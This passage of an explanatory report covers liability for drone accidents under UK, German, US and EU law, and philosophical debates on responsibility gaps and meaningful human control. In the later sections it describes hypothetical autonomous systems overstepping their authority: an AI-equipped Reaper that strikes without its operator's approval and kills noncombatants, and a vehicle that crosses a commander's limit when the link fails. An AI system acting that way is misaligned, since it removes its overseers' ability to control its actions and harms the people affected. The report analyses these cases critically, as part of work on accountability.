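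### Germany's keeper and the limits on payment

German law also imposes strict liability but puts it on the *Halter*, or keeper. Hartmann and colleagues define the keeper as whoever uses the aircraft for their own account and controls its use. A delivery company can therefore be the keeper of a drone it leases. The keeper has to pay even if lightning brought the drone down.

If someone uses the drone without the keeper's knowledge and consent, generally only that user is strictly liable. This exception might cover an attacker who took over the controls, but it is less clear that someone who only sent false position signals was "using" the drone. The delivery company would have good reason to invoke the exception, since the pedestrian might never find the attacker.

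Unlike the UK, Germany limits the payment. Hartmann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the limit for injury to a person was €600,000, or €36,000 a year for someone who had lost the ability to work. The victim also normally had to report the damage within three months.

A victim with larger losses can bring an ordinary fault-based claim, which has no limit, against the keeper or anyone else whose carelessness contributed, so the ground operator's conduct matters again. If the pedestrian had lost €900,000, the first €600,000 would be payable regardless of fault, but the other €300,000 would require proof that somebody had been careless.

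Under EU law, the rules of the country where the damage occurs generally apply, so if a drone takes off in Germany and injures someone in France, the claim will usually fall under French law.

### Negligence and the employer in the US

State law governs most accident liability in the US. A few states make aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground, but in most states the injured person would have to prove negligence. This means showing that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused the injury.

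An employer is generally liable for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the ground operator carelessly ignored the camera picture, the pedestrian could therefore claim compensation from the delivery company, which is far more likely to have the money. The rule does not usually cover independent contractors, so a shop that hired a separate drone company would have a good argument that it should not pay for that company's mistakes.

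This route fails if the operator acted reasonably, because it depends on an employee's negligence. The pedestrian would then have to show that the company itself was negligent, for example by assigning one person too many drones. Staffing records and earlier overloads would be important evidence. If the FAA adopts the workload limit in its Part 108 proposal, a breach of that limit could also support the claim.

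Removing the operator makes the employer's liability even harder to use. England has the same problem where section 76 does not apply. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* summarises a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, that an employer can be liable when an employee uses AI negligently, but nobody can be liable for the AI as though it were an employee. Someone injured by a fully automated flight would need to identify a careless decision by a person or company, or a defect.

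US courts can sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself, if that kind of accident seldom happens without carelessness. A delivery drone striking a pedestrian might qualify, but evidence of false GPS signals would give the company another explanation. The Orlando lawsuit is unlikely to test these arguments because the parties have proposed to settle.

### An Amazon drone on a Michigan garage

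Small claims may never reach a court. On 20 November 2026, an Amazon drone crashed onto a garage in Huntington Woods, Michigan, after making a delivery. Nobody was hurt. WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods garage* reports that the customer, Jim Brennan, said the drone had hit a fibre-optic line as it climbed away and had lost a propeller.

The drone, which weighs about 83 pounds (38 kilograms), ended up between the neighbour's garage roof and an electrical cable. The electricity company briefly cut power to the home so crews could remove the drone, according to CBS News' *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods home*. The garage's owner, Logan Coomes, described lifted shingles and a small opening near the peak of the roof.

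Coomes said that Amazon was happy to help with any damage and had given him a $100 gift card. His account does not establish that Amazon accepted legal liability or how much it paid. Neither WXYZ nor CBS News says whether a ground operator was monitoring the drone or could have stopped it. In late November the FAA was investigating and the NTSB had not decided whether to open a formal investigation, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did an Amazon drone crash in Huntington Woods, Michigan?* (2026).

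Amazon had paid for a repair after a similar accident a year earlier, when one of its drones clipped an overhead internet cable in Waco, Texas, according to HNGN's *Amazon Delivery Drone Activates Safety Feature After Hitting Overhead Cable* (2025). Paying for a cable or a few shingles is cheaper than arguing about fault, so these cases are little evidence of how a company would respond to a claim for a serious injury.

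### Was the drone defective?

Product liability lets the pedestrian claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but only if the drone was defective. Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The Act covers injury and damage to private property, but not damage to a shop or to the drone itself.

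In the example, the manufacturer could say that the drone worked as designed and that an attacker fed it false information. The pedestrian would reply that a drone flying over a town should compare its GPS position with its other sensors and land if they disagree. Most US states test for design defects by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger enough to justify its cost and any loss of usefulness. If similar drones already used an affordable cross-check, that would be strong evidence for the pedestrian. The manufacturer would have a better case if the only reliable protection made the drone too heavy to carry a parcel.

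The manufacturer could also argue that it sold the drone for supervised use and told customers to watch the camera picture. When a UK court decides whether a product is defective, it considers the instructions, but also how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. Supervisors often miss rare events, so telling them to pay constant attention is a weak substitute for an automatic check, especially if the map wrongly shows the drone on course.

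Software built into the drone when it is sold is part of the product, but Leloudas and Bulut report that English courts have not decided whether the 1987 Act covers a separate update. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement treats pure software as generally outside the Act. The Act also applies to the product as it was when supplied. If an update sent a year later disabled the GPS cross-check, the pedestrian might have to prove that the supplier was negligent.

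#### The EU's new directive

Directive 2024/2853 closes much of this gap in the EU. According to Leloudas and Bulut, member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market from that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so two identical drones in the same fleet could be subject to different rules for years.

The directive treats software as a product, whether it is built into a device, downloaded or used through the cloud. It also covers digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. A company that supplies navigation software can therefore be liable as a manufacturer. The drone's manufacturer can be liable too if it authorised the software or kept control over updates. The drone manufacturer can no longer avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale if the cause was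 a faulty update under its control or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Courts must also take account of cybersecurity requirements, so protection against false signals is relevant.

The pedestrian still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in two ways:

- **Disclosure.** If the pedestrian presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as flight logs and test results. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
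- **Presumptions of defect.** The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety requirements or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. A further presumption can help when the case is so technically complex that proof is excessively difficult. The manufacturer can challenge these presumptions with evidence of its own.

The disclosure rule could make the largest difference to the pedestrian, who has no other way to find out whether the drone detected a conflict between its sensors, but it only helps if somebody kept the data. Ramirez points out that Europe's digital traffic system for drones has no equivalent of an airliner's flight recorder and the evidence may be spread among several companies and countries.

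The new directive keeps the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It would probably fail in the example, because false GPS signals are a well-known danger. The defence could be more useful to a manufacturer whose software keeps learning after the sale and develops an unforeseen fault. Leloudas and Bulut consider this one of the main questions the directive leaves open.

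### Insurance behind the promise to pay

An injured person's right to £400,000 is worth little if the company that owes it cannot pay. One serious injury could easily bankrupt a small company such as Alauda, whose drone flew away at Goodwood.

Commercial drone operators in the UK must insure against injury and damage to third parties, under a rule inherited from the EU. Germany requires every drone keeper to have insurance. In the US, the FAA's Part 107 rules for small drones do not require insurance, although air carriers generally need liability cover.

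The UK government has promised legislation that would let ministers set insurance requirements for new kinds of aircraft. The Law Commission recommends that the review of these requirements consider cases where one person pilots several drones, the overall risk of an operation, access to accident data and damage caused by war. Many respondents to its consultation thought that risk should matter more than a drone's weight or whether the flight was commercial. That makes sense, since a light drone over a crowd can endanger more people than a heavy one over the sea.

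Fleet insurance also needs to allow for a single cause injuring several people. One transmitter sending false GPS signals could mislead several drones at once, so a policy limit that is ample for one injured pedestrian may be too low for ten.

### Recovering the money from the other companies

The delivery company or its insurer can pay the pedestrian first and then try to recover the money from others who were responsible. Under Section 76, an owner who is liable only because of the strict rule is entitled to claim the whole amount from anyone else who is legally liable for the same loss.

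The company could lose this advantage if its ground operator was careless. It would then be liable for its employee's negligence as well as under the strict rule, and a court would normally divide the cost according to each party's responsibility. The table shows how this might work if the manufacturer and the traffic service were both liable and the manufacturer's responsibility was two and a half times the traffic service's. The shares and the contract limit are invented.

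| Situation | Delivery company bears | Manufacturer bears | Traffic service bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ground operator had no realistic chance to intervene | £0 | £286,000 | £114,000 |
| The ground operator was careless and 30% responsible | £120,000 | £200,000 | £80,000 |
| The same, but the sales contract limits the manufacturer's payment to the delivery company to £50,000 | £270,000 | £50,000 | £80,000 |

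The pedestrian receives £400,000 in every case, so a missed intervention can reduce the manufacturer's final share but not the victim's compensation. The EU directive also prevents a manufacturer from paying the victim less because a third party's act or omission contributed to the harm, but the manufacturer can seek a contribution from that party under national law.

In many US states, by contrast, each defendant may have to pay only its own share of the damages. The manufacturer could then reduce what it owes the pedestrian by proving that the ground operator was partly responsible. If the operator's employer had no money or insurance, the pedestrian would bear the operator's share of the loss.

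After the victim has been paid, the main dispute can be over the ground operator's conduct. The manufacturer gains by arguing that an attentive person would have stopped the drone, while the delivery company gains by defending its employee. A court should give the missed intervention little weight if the manufacturer's display showed the drone on course, but much more if the operator ignored a clear alarm from the drone. An English employer can in principle also reclaim damages from a careless employee, but this is rare.

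Contracts may matter more than either argument. Leloudas and Bulut warn that limits on liability in sales contracts can prevent an owner from recovering much from a manufacturer. Ramirez expects traffic-service providers to impose similar limits, because a delivery company that rejects their terms will not be able to fly. This prediction is based on how technology companies usually write contracts, but it is plausible, particularly where only one provider serves an area.

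### Should the organisation pay regardless of fault?

The best reason for making the operating organisation pay is that the pedestrian did not choose the risk and cannot investigate it. The organisation chose to fly over the town, earns money from doing so, and can buy insurance or spread the cost across its deliveries. Amazon told CBS News that it delivers almost 6,000 packages a day by drone. At that rate, one $500,000 injury a year would add about 23 cents to each delivery.

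Strict liability also gives the organisation a reason to prevent accidents that no court would blame on negligence. A company that must pay for every injury saves money by fitting a better sensor or hiring another ground operator whenever that costs less than the injuries it prevents. And the victim's lawyer does not need to portray the ground operator as careless, which removes one source of pressure to make that person a moral crumple zone.

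The main objection is that the organisation may have to pay for somebody else's mistake. Hartmann and colleagues describe the English rule as "highly punitive" for commercial operators, who depend entirely on the manufacturer when nobody can override the software. They worry that manufacturers will have less incentive to improve collision-avoidance systems. Leloudas and Bulut make a similar argument and say that technical failures are becoming the main source of accidents. The AAIB recorded 54 UK drone incidents in 2024, of which 14 involved a component failure and 12 a lost link, together 48% of the total.

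Those figures do not show that products were defective in 48% of incidents. Radio interference can break a working link, and a component can fail because somebody assembled it badly, as appears to have happened with the motor arm at West Bridgford. Organisations choose which drones to buy, so manufacturers have a commercial incentive to make safer ones even if victims never sue them. That incentive is much weaker when a defect is hidden or when a small company has few suppliers to choose from.

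The objection is therefore a good reason to make it easier to recover compensation costs from manufacturers, but not to make the pedestrian wait while companies argue about software. The UK could keep strict liability but move it from the owner to whoever controls the flights, as Germany does, without copying Germany's limits on compensation. It would also need to let that organisation obtain the manufacturer's evidence, and stop standard contracts from blocking most of its claim against the manufacturer. Otherwise a small delivery company could still have to pay for a defect it had no way to find.

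## Meaningful human control and the responsibility gap

A court can order a drone's owner to pay an injured pedestrian without finding anyone at fault. The pedestrian may still want to know who did wrong, and philosophers disagree about whether there is always an answer. A responsibility gap occurs when someone should answer for a harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. The most widely discussed proposal for preventing these gaps is meaningful human control, which requires humans to have enough influence over a system and enough understanding of it to be responsible for what it does.

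### Matthias on machines that learn

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, argued that machines which learn during use cause harms of this kind. He uses "operator" for whoever puts a machine to work, which for a drone could be the ground operator or the operating organisation. With "user" in place of that word, his argument runs as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for something only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
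2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual specifies how the machine will behave, so the user is responsible when it behaves that way and the manufacturer when it does not. A user who burns down a house with a normal candle is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.
3. A learning machine changes its own behaviour during use, so neither the user nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
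4. Human supervision cannot always restore control. The machine may have better information than the supervisor or work too fast, or supervision may cost too much.
5. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of the machine's actions, and blaming anyone for them would be unjust.
6. Society will keep using these machines because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Matthias illustrates the change with two versions of an accident on Mars. In the first, a NASA technician drives a vehicle by remote control. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, and society bears the loss. In the second version, the vehicle steers itself, using what it has learned from its camera pictures about which ground is easy to cross. When it falls into a hole, the technician can say he gave no command, and the programmer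 can say the learning method was sound and the vehicle gathered the decisive data after it landed.

Few of the drone accidents described so far fit this argument. The prototype circuit board at Goodwood, the misplaced show centre in Orlando and the one-second braking pause in Uber's test car all resulted from human decisions. Responsibility for those decisions may be hard to divide, but somebody had control over each of them.

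The argument is also weaker than it looks for machines that do learn, because step 5 does not follow from step 3. Suppose a delivery company makes 6,000 drone deliveries a day, and its landing software, which learns from experience, picks a dangerous spot once in 200,000 landings (an invented rate). Nobody can predict which landing will go wrong, but the company can predict about 11 dangerous landings a year:

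*6,000 × 365 ÷ 200,000 ≈ 11*

Matthias anticipates this point and replies that a statistical fact does not rule out errors, so it cannot settle who is responsible for a particular error. The company did choose to run the risk, and it could have kept its drones away from playgrounds, although Matthias is right that it did not choose the particular landing. He partly concedes this when he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without warning of its dangers.

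### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). His first premise is that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then imagines an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

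- **The programmers.** They may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and they do not control choices that it makes on the basis of its own experience.
- **The commander.** He or she sent the weapon out but did not choose the target. Blaming the commander becomes less fair as the weapon decides more for itself.
- **The machine.** It cannot suffer, so nobody could meaningfully punish it.

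Sparrow concludes that it would be unethical for armies to use a weapon that creates a responsibility gap. Matthias instead expects society to keep its learning machines and find a new way to deal with the gap.

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that international criminal law requires intent, knowledge or recklessness for a conviction. After an unlawful attack by an autonomous weapon, everyone from the software engineer to the commander could cite their limited role and the machine's unpredictability in their defence. A court might then be unable to convict anyone, even if the same attack by a human would have been a war crime.

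Sparrow's reasoning about the commander is the most disputable part of his argument. A commander who knows that a weapon sometimes attacks surrendering people, and sends it where soldiers are likely to surrender, has done something blameworthy before the weapon selects a target. The legal category of recklessness exists partly to cover such decisions. Sparrow's argument is stronger when the commander had good reason to trust the weapon and it failed in a way nobody had foreseen.

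### Deployers, groups and harmless gaps

Critics of the responsibility gap often look first to the people who deploy the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observe in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. On this view, a company that uses a drone it cannot fully predict has accepted the consequences. Matthias himself later put more emphasis on corporations, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

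This reply works only if the deployer knew about the risk or should have known. If a manufacturer conceals a fault in a drone it sells to a police force, the police have not knowingly accepted that risk, and the manufacturer deserves the blame. If everyone took reasonable care and nobody could have discovered the problem, there may be no one to blame.

A second group of critics argues that people can share responsibility, or that an organisation can bear it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, describes how everyone involved can deflect blame. The designers say they built only an early framework, the testers say the system met its requirements, the managers say they relied on experts, and the ground operator says the system acted by itself. Each excuse may be partly true. But an organisation can write procedures, investigate its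 failures and change its behaviour, so it is reasonable to blame it even when no single employee did anything terrible. Sky Elements' lack of a formal second check in Orlando was an organisational failure of this kind.

Where particular people made bad decisions, they should be held responsible as well as the organisation, because a company cannot feel guilt or go to prison, and managers can hide behind its name.

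Other philosophers deny that the gap matters much. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that people's ordinary ways of demanding answers and assigning blame are flexible enough to handle such machines. John Danaher argues that some gaps may even be welcome, because leaving a tragic choice to a machine can spare a person the moral burden of making it. Harm without a culprit is nothing new, as Matthias's sandstorm shows, and societies already use insurance and taxes to spread the cost.

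Whether a responsibility gap is harmless depends on which kind of responsibility is missing. In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the responsibility gap into four gaps. The definitions in the table follow Longo's summary, and the drone examples are invented.

| Gap | What is missing | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who can legitimately be blamed for the harm | A carefully tested drone learns an unforeseen manoeuvre and hits a cyclist. |
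| Moral accountability | A person who can explain to others why it happened | The ground operator and the engineers cannot say why the drone turned. |
| Public accountability | An explanation to citizens from a public body | A police force cannot tell residents why its software sent a drone over their homes. |
| Active responsibility | A person who is aware, able and motivated enough to prevent the harm | Each of two pilots assumes that the other is watching the battery. |

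Strict liability would get the cyclist in the first example compensated but would not by itself close any of the four gaps. The culpability gap may be tolerable if the accident was nobody's fault and the cyclist is properly compensated. The active responsibility gap is much harder to excuse, because it exists before anyone is hurt and an organisation can usually fix it by giving somebody a clear task and the means to do it. This gap can also arise with machines that don't learn.

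### How "meaningful human control" became a requirement

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in a 2013 report on UK policy, although Amoroso and Tamburrini trace an earlier use, in writing about robotic warfare, to 2001–02. Article 36 wanted humans to control each attack, and it named three elements of that control: information, a positive action by a human to start the attack, and accountability.

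In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) tried to derive a definition from the way armed forces already use weapons. They did not think the human had to see the target. They count a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range as having meaningful control, even though the pilot may have only seconds to fire and depends entirely on sensors and computers to find the aircraft.

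Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* as a briefing paper for a UN meeting in 2016. The paper starts from the premises that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any substantive sense.

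| | Article 36 | Horowitz and Scharre | Roff and Moyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What humans must know | The target area, why the system suggested the target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects | Enough about the target, weapon and context to judge whether the attack is lawful | The intended outcome, how the technology works and the context of use |
| What humans must do | Start the attack by a positive action | Make an informed, conscious decision | Act in time, with the potential for timely intervention |
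| What the technology needs | Not a separate element | Proper design and testing, plus training for its operators | Predictability, reliability and transparency |
| Who answers afterwards | Those who assess the information and carry out the attack | A purpose of the other elements | People involved, and the organisations behind the system |

Roff and Moyes say that the timely intervention in their third element could come from a person, another system or a process, and that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. A parachute that opens automatically when a drone's motors fail could therefore contribute to human control, although no human could react that fast.

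Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, objects to all three of Article 36's elements. She argues that the law of war already requires attackers to gather information, that requiring a human to start each attack gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive, and that accountability applies after the attack and doesn't affect how the weapon behaves.

Her second objection identifies a real drawback but does not show that it is too serious to accept. In her third, she overlooks people's ability to anticipate blame. A commander who expects to answer for a strike has a reason to ask harder questions before approving the weapon. Roff and Moyes make the same point when they say that accountability also guides behaviour in advance.

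### Tracking and tracing

All these lists leave open why the elements matter and how much of each is enough. To answer these questions, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. It holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it meets two conditions: it must be able to respond to good reasons for acting differently, and it must be the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia, for example, may see good reason to go outside and help a neighbour but be unable to, so the process fails the first condition.

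A drone, its software and the people around it can form a single decision-making process in this sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for keeping such a process under meaningful human control.

**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They explain it using Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would have happened if the facts had been different. For a system that must avoid children, the test has two halves:

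*If a child were there, the system would register a child.*

*If no child were there, the system would not register one.*

The system must then change its behaviour as the relevant people's reasons require. A correct result in one case is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It seemed to work, but most of the wolf pictures had snow in them and the program was detecting the snow, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

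**Tracing** requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. Longo explains that this person must properly understand what the system can do and their own moral role in its use. They need not have been in control at the moment of the harm. A drunk driver who cannot brake in time is still responsible, because they chose to drink before driving. Similarly, some of the ground operator's duties come before the flight. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that users must check whether the system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible.

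In the Tempe crash, Uber's software failed the tracking condition because it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It responded to where Elaine Herzberg was walking when it should have responded to her being a person. The tracing condition could still be met, because Rafaela Vasquez had been trained for this hazard and knew her duty, and Uber's managers knew that some drivers broke the phone rule.

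### A stop button that fails and a drone that needs none

Suppose a delivery drone lowers parcels into gardens and uses software to recognise people from above. Its designers trained the software on pictures taken in sunshine, so it detects shadows rather than people. On a cloudy day, the software misses a child below and the drone starts to lower the parcel. A ground operator supervising ten drones has a stop button, but the screen marks the garden as clear.

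This arrangement fails at tracking, because the drone responds to shadows and the operator has no information to correct the mistake. It may also fail at tracing. The manufacturer told the delivery company that the software detects people, the company told the operator the same, and none of them knew about the shadows. The operator has the legal power to intervene and would probably count as the remote pilot. If the parcel hurts the child, the operator could easily become a moral crumple zone.

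Suppose another drone carries medicine across an empty estuary, and nobody can send it a command during the flight. It turns back if its sensors detect a boat on the route, and lands only if they show that the pad is clear. An engineer has tested this in fog, rain and low sun. A named manager understands what the tests covered, has read the list of conditions in which the sensors fail, and has accepted responsibility for grounding the drone in those conditions. Under UK law, this would be an autonomous operation, yet it could satisfy both conditions.

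The drone would not satisfy these conditions everywhere. If the estuary filled with swimmers its sensors could not detect, the drone would no longer respond to the most important reason for turning back. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe their conditions as necessary, so meeting both does not prove that human control is adequate. Meaningful control also does not make the system's purpose good, since a drone can respond perfectly to the reasons of someone who wants to do harm.

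A stop button is still useful when it gives the human a real chance to act on something the software has missed. Longo, drawing on a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues, says effective oversight requires the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and appropriate intentions. A stop button provides only part of the power to change the outcome. The West Bridgford pilot lacked that power, the Nogales pilot lacked the knowledge, and Vasquez arguably lacked the self-control.

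### The drone that fired before its operator answered

Trabucco opens her article with a hypothetical strike by an MQ-9 Reaper equipped with artificial intelligence. The drone detects what it identifies as enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote location, and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. It requests authorisation to strike. The ground operator is still deliberating when three seconds remain for the best strike conditions. With one second left, the drone fires without having received either approval or rejection, and six noncombatants die.

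If the countdown started when the drone sent its request, the strike came 14 seconds later. Assuming a satellite delay of half a second each way, the operator had 13 seconds to understand the request and send a rejection. That is longer than the West Bridgford pilot had, but the operator had to judge from a screen whether the people in a moving vehicle were legitimate targets and who else was nearby.

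The drone fails at tracking if the people who deployed it wanted to avoid killing noncombatants, as they presumably did. It may have mistaken the people in the vehicle for enemy forces or missed bystanders, but Trabucco does not say which. One error does not necessarily make a system unacceptable, because no sensor is perfect and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a reasonable threshold of reliability. But the drone also ignored the operator's hesitation, which was evidence that a strike might be wrong.

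Tracking does not always require obedience to the ground operator. A drone could respond to the reasons of a commander who had approved strikes in remote areas in advance, and Trabucco's description suggests that a planner had done so. The following people could then be candidates for tracing:

| Person | Decision | When the outcome traces back to that person |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Let the drone fire without an answer | The designer knew, or should have known, that operators would often need more time. |
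| Tester | Approved the drone's identification of targets and people nearby | The tests left out situations like this one, and the tester did not warn the commander. |
| Commander or planner | Allowed the drone to strike in remote areas | He or she understood that it could fire without an answer and accepted the danger to people nearby. |
| Ground operator | Kept deliberating | Training had made clear that silence would lead to a strike, and there was enough time to reject it. |

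The planner and the designer look more responsible than the ground operator. If the evidence was unclear, the operator was right to deliberate, and the system fired because no answer came before the countdown ended. The operator would share the blame only if they knew the drone would do this and could have pressed "reject" while continuing to examine the picture. If nobody in the chain understood that the drone could fire without an answer, tracing fails and there may be a real culpability gap. Even then, the people who approved the weapon without asking whether this could happen would have neglected their active responsibility.

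The simplest change would be for the drone to hold fire unless the operator approves the strike. It would then miss some enemy vehicles, just as a drone whose motors stop when the radio link fails will sometimes come down unnecessarily. When a strike could kill civilians, letting a vehicle escape is usually the smaller loss. The choice is different for a defensive weapon when a missile will hit an occupied ship in 15 seconds, because waiting for an operator's approval could get the crew killed.

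### Control by target, by organisation or by command

Differences like this persuaded Amoroso and Tamburrini to stop looking for one standard for all weapons. They adapt five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and would require the two highest unless states agree on an exception.

| Level | Division of work | When it would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack. | By default |
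| L2 | The program suggests targets and a human chooses. | By default |
| L3 | The program selects a target and a human must approve the attack. | For targets identified in advance, or in structured settings where a human confirms that no civilians are present |
| L4 | The program selects and attacks, while a human can abort. | Possibly for defending occupied sites or vehicles |
| L5 | The program selects and attacks without further human involvement. | Never |

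"If–then" rules would set the exceptions according to the mission, its location and how the weapon works. Swarming, loitering (circling while waiting for a target) and learned decision-making would all count in favour of more human control because they make the weapon harder to predict.

The West Point drone appears to operate at L3 while it waits for approval, but it then fires without approval, which is L5 and forbidden under this scheme. A rule could catch this flaw before deployment. But a rule that depends on location is hard to apply to a moving vehicle, since the vehicle can go from a remote road to a residential street within 15 seconds, and the program's own prediction may determine which rule applies.

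Merel Ekelhof objects to the focus on the moment of attack. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law and policy blog, she describes a routine mission by a crewed F-16 fighter jet against a military compound, on a cloudy night with heavy rain. The people with the most control over the strike do their work before take-off, when they choose the target, check its legality, estimate the harm to civilians and select a satellite-guided bomb. The pilot flies to the right area, presses the release when the computer suggests it, and will probably never see the compound.

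Ekelhof concludes that control is spread over the whole targeting process and that the useful question is whether the military organisation controls its critical decisions. This account is more accurate than one that places all control with the pilot. It also fits the civil drone accidents, in which the decisive choice was often about design, maintenance or preparation.

But good planning cannot respond to later events. If a bus full of civilians stopped at the compound after the lawyers had approved the target, the F-16 pilot could not see it through the cloud, so somebody else would have to be watching and able to call off the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini similarly object that a Dutch proposal to locate control at the planning stage offers little help with unexpected targets and becomes dangerous when a weapon operates among civilians. Many people can share control, but the organisation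 has to make sure that it continues until the attack is over.

#### Meaningful human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace control with command in *Meaningful Human Command*. Many Western armies use "mission command", in which a commander states a mission's purpose and limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this to machines, arguing that constant human control wastes an autonomous system's speed and fails when an enemy jams the radio link. They took the phrase "meaningful human command" from Devitt (2023), who proposed giving machines advance instructions modelled on the directives patients write in case they later cannot speak for themselves.

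Their fictional example is an uncrewed ground vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, any detour that would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a 7% detour. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through at first, so it takes the detour without waiting. The commander approves when the report arrives, and the soldier reaches hospital.

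Waiting for permission could have killed the soldier, and most commanders would probably have wanted the vehicle to continue. But because nobody answered, the vehicle crossed a limit its commander had set, as the West Point drone also appears to have done. A limit that disappears when the link fails gives little protection when it is most needed. A commander should therefore say in advance which limits the machine may relax and which it must keep, such as a rule against attacking without approval.

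Hepworth and colleagues also argue that autonomous weapons create no accountability gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to their use. Investigators can question the people in that chain, but perhaps none of them understood the system well enough to deserve blame, so the chain does not satisfy the tracing condition by itself.

### Is the term too vague to guide a designer?

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition, meaningful human control could become an "empty platitude". Eleven years later, there is still no agreed definition, and the UN expert group on autonomous weapons has moved to other wording (see the section on armed drones). Amoroso and Tamburrini see some benefit in the ambiguity because it lets governments that disagree keep negotiating. However, the ambiguity does not help an engineer decide how long a warning should stay on a screen.

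Tracking and tracing give designers practical requirements. The maker of the parcel drone would have to list the things that should stop a delivery, test each of them in sun, cloud and rain, and tell the delivery company which tests the drone failed. The company would have to name someone who understood the results. These are ordinary engineering and management tasks, and they could have exposed the drone's reliance on shadows.

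The theory does not settle whose reasons count when a commander, a ground operator and a person on the ground want different things, or how reliably the system must respond to those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that both questions remain open. No definition could answer them for every drone, so regulators will have to set thresholds for particular uses.

Longo raises a deeper objection, that theories equating responsibility with control assume a person who can always intervene with full awareness, which real ground operators seldom can. Longo would ask whether operators can recognise relevant reasons and respond properly within their role, and whether the organisation reviews mistakes fairly. Such a review would treat overload or lack of competence, deliberate rule-breaking, and reasonable disagreement about the rules as separate cases. This is a better way to judge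 the people involved, but it cannot replace a test of the system, because a well-trained operator with a fair employer may still have no time to stop a strike.

### When nominal control becomes the accepted standard

A vague requirement can also weaken through use. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied air defence, where automated weapons have a long history. They found that the people supervising these systems often had too little time, information or understanding to question the computer's recommendations. In one of their cases, a US Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile in 2003, and the battery shot it down, killing both crew members. Bode and Watts argue that states have gradually come to treat this minimal human role as appropriate, although they never openly agreed to make it the standard.

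This finding is a problem for anyone who derives the meaning of control from current practice. Horowitz and Scharre say that a usable definition must account for how armed forces have used weapons. That keeps a definition realistic, but if existing control is nominal, it can also allow what the requirement was supposed to prevent. Amoroso and Tamburrini's possible exception for defensive weapons covers the kind of system in which Bode and Watts found the problem. There may be no slower way to stop an incoming missile. If so, it would be more honest to say that the machine makes the decision, and to hold the people who switch it on responsible for where and when they do so.

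Civil drone companies could drift in the same direction if regulators accept a stop button and a signed form as proof of control. Realistic trials before approval would help prevent this, but only if there were enough of them. If a crew stops a dangerous drone in 20 trials out of 20, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

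## Armed drones: two strikes and the rules on human control

Realistic trials can show whether a crew can stop a drone, but not whether the crew will recognise a reason to stop it. On 29 August 2021, a US crew in full control of a Reaper drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, because the people watching had misread what they saw. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone that apparently had no link to any ground operator killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. The international rules now under discussion deal with strikes like the one in Zaporizhzhia and would not have prevented the Kabul strike.

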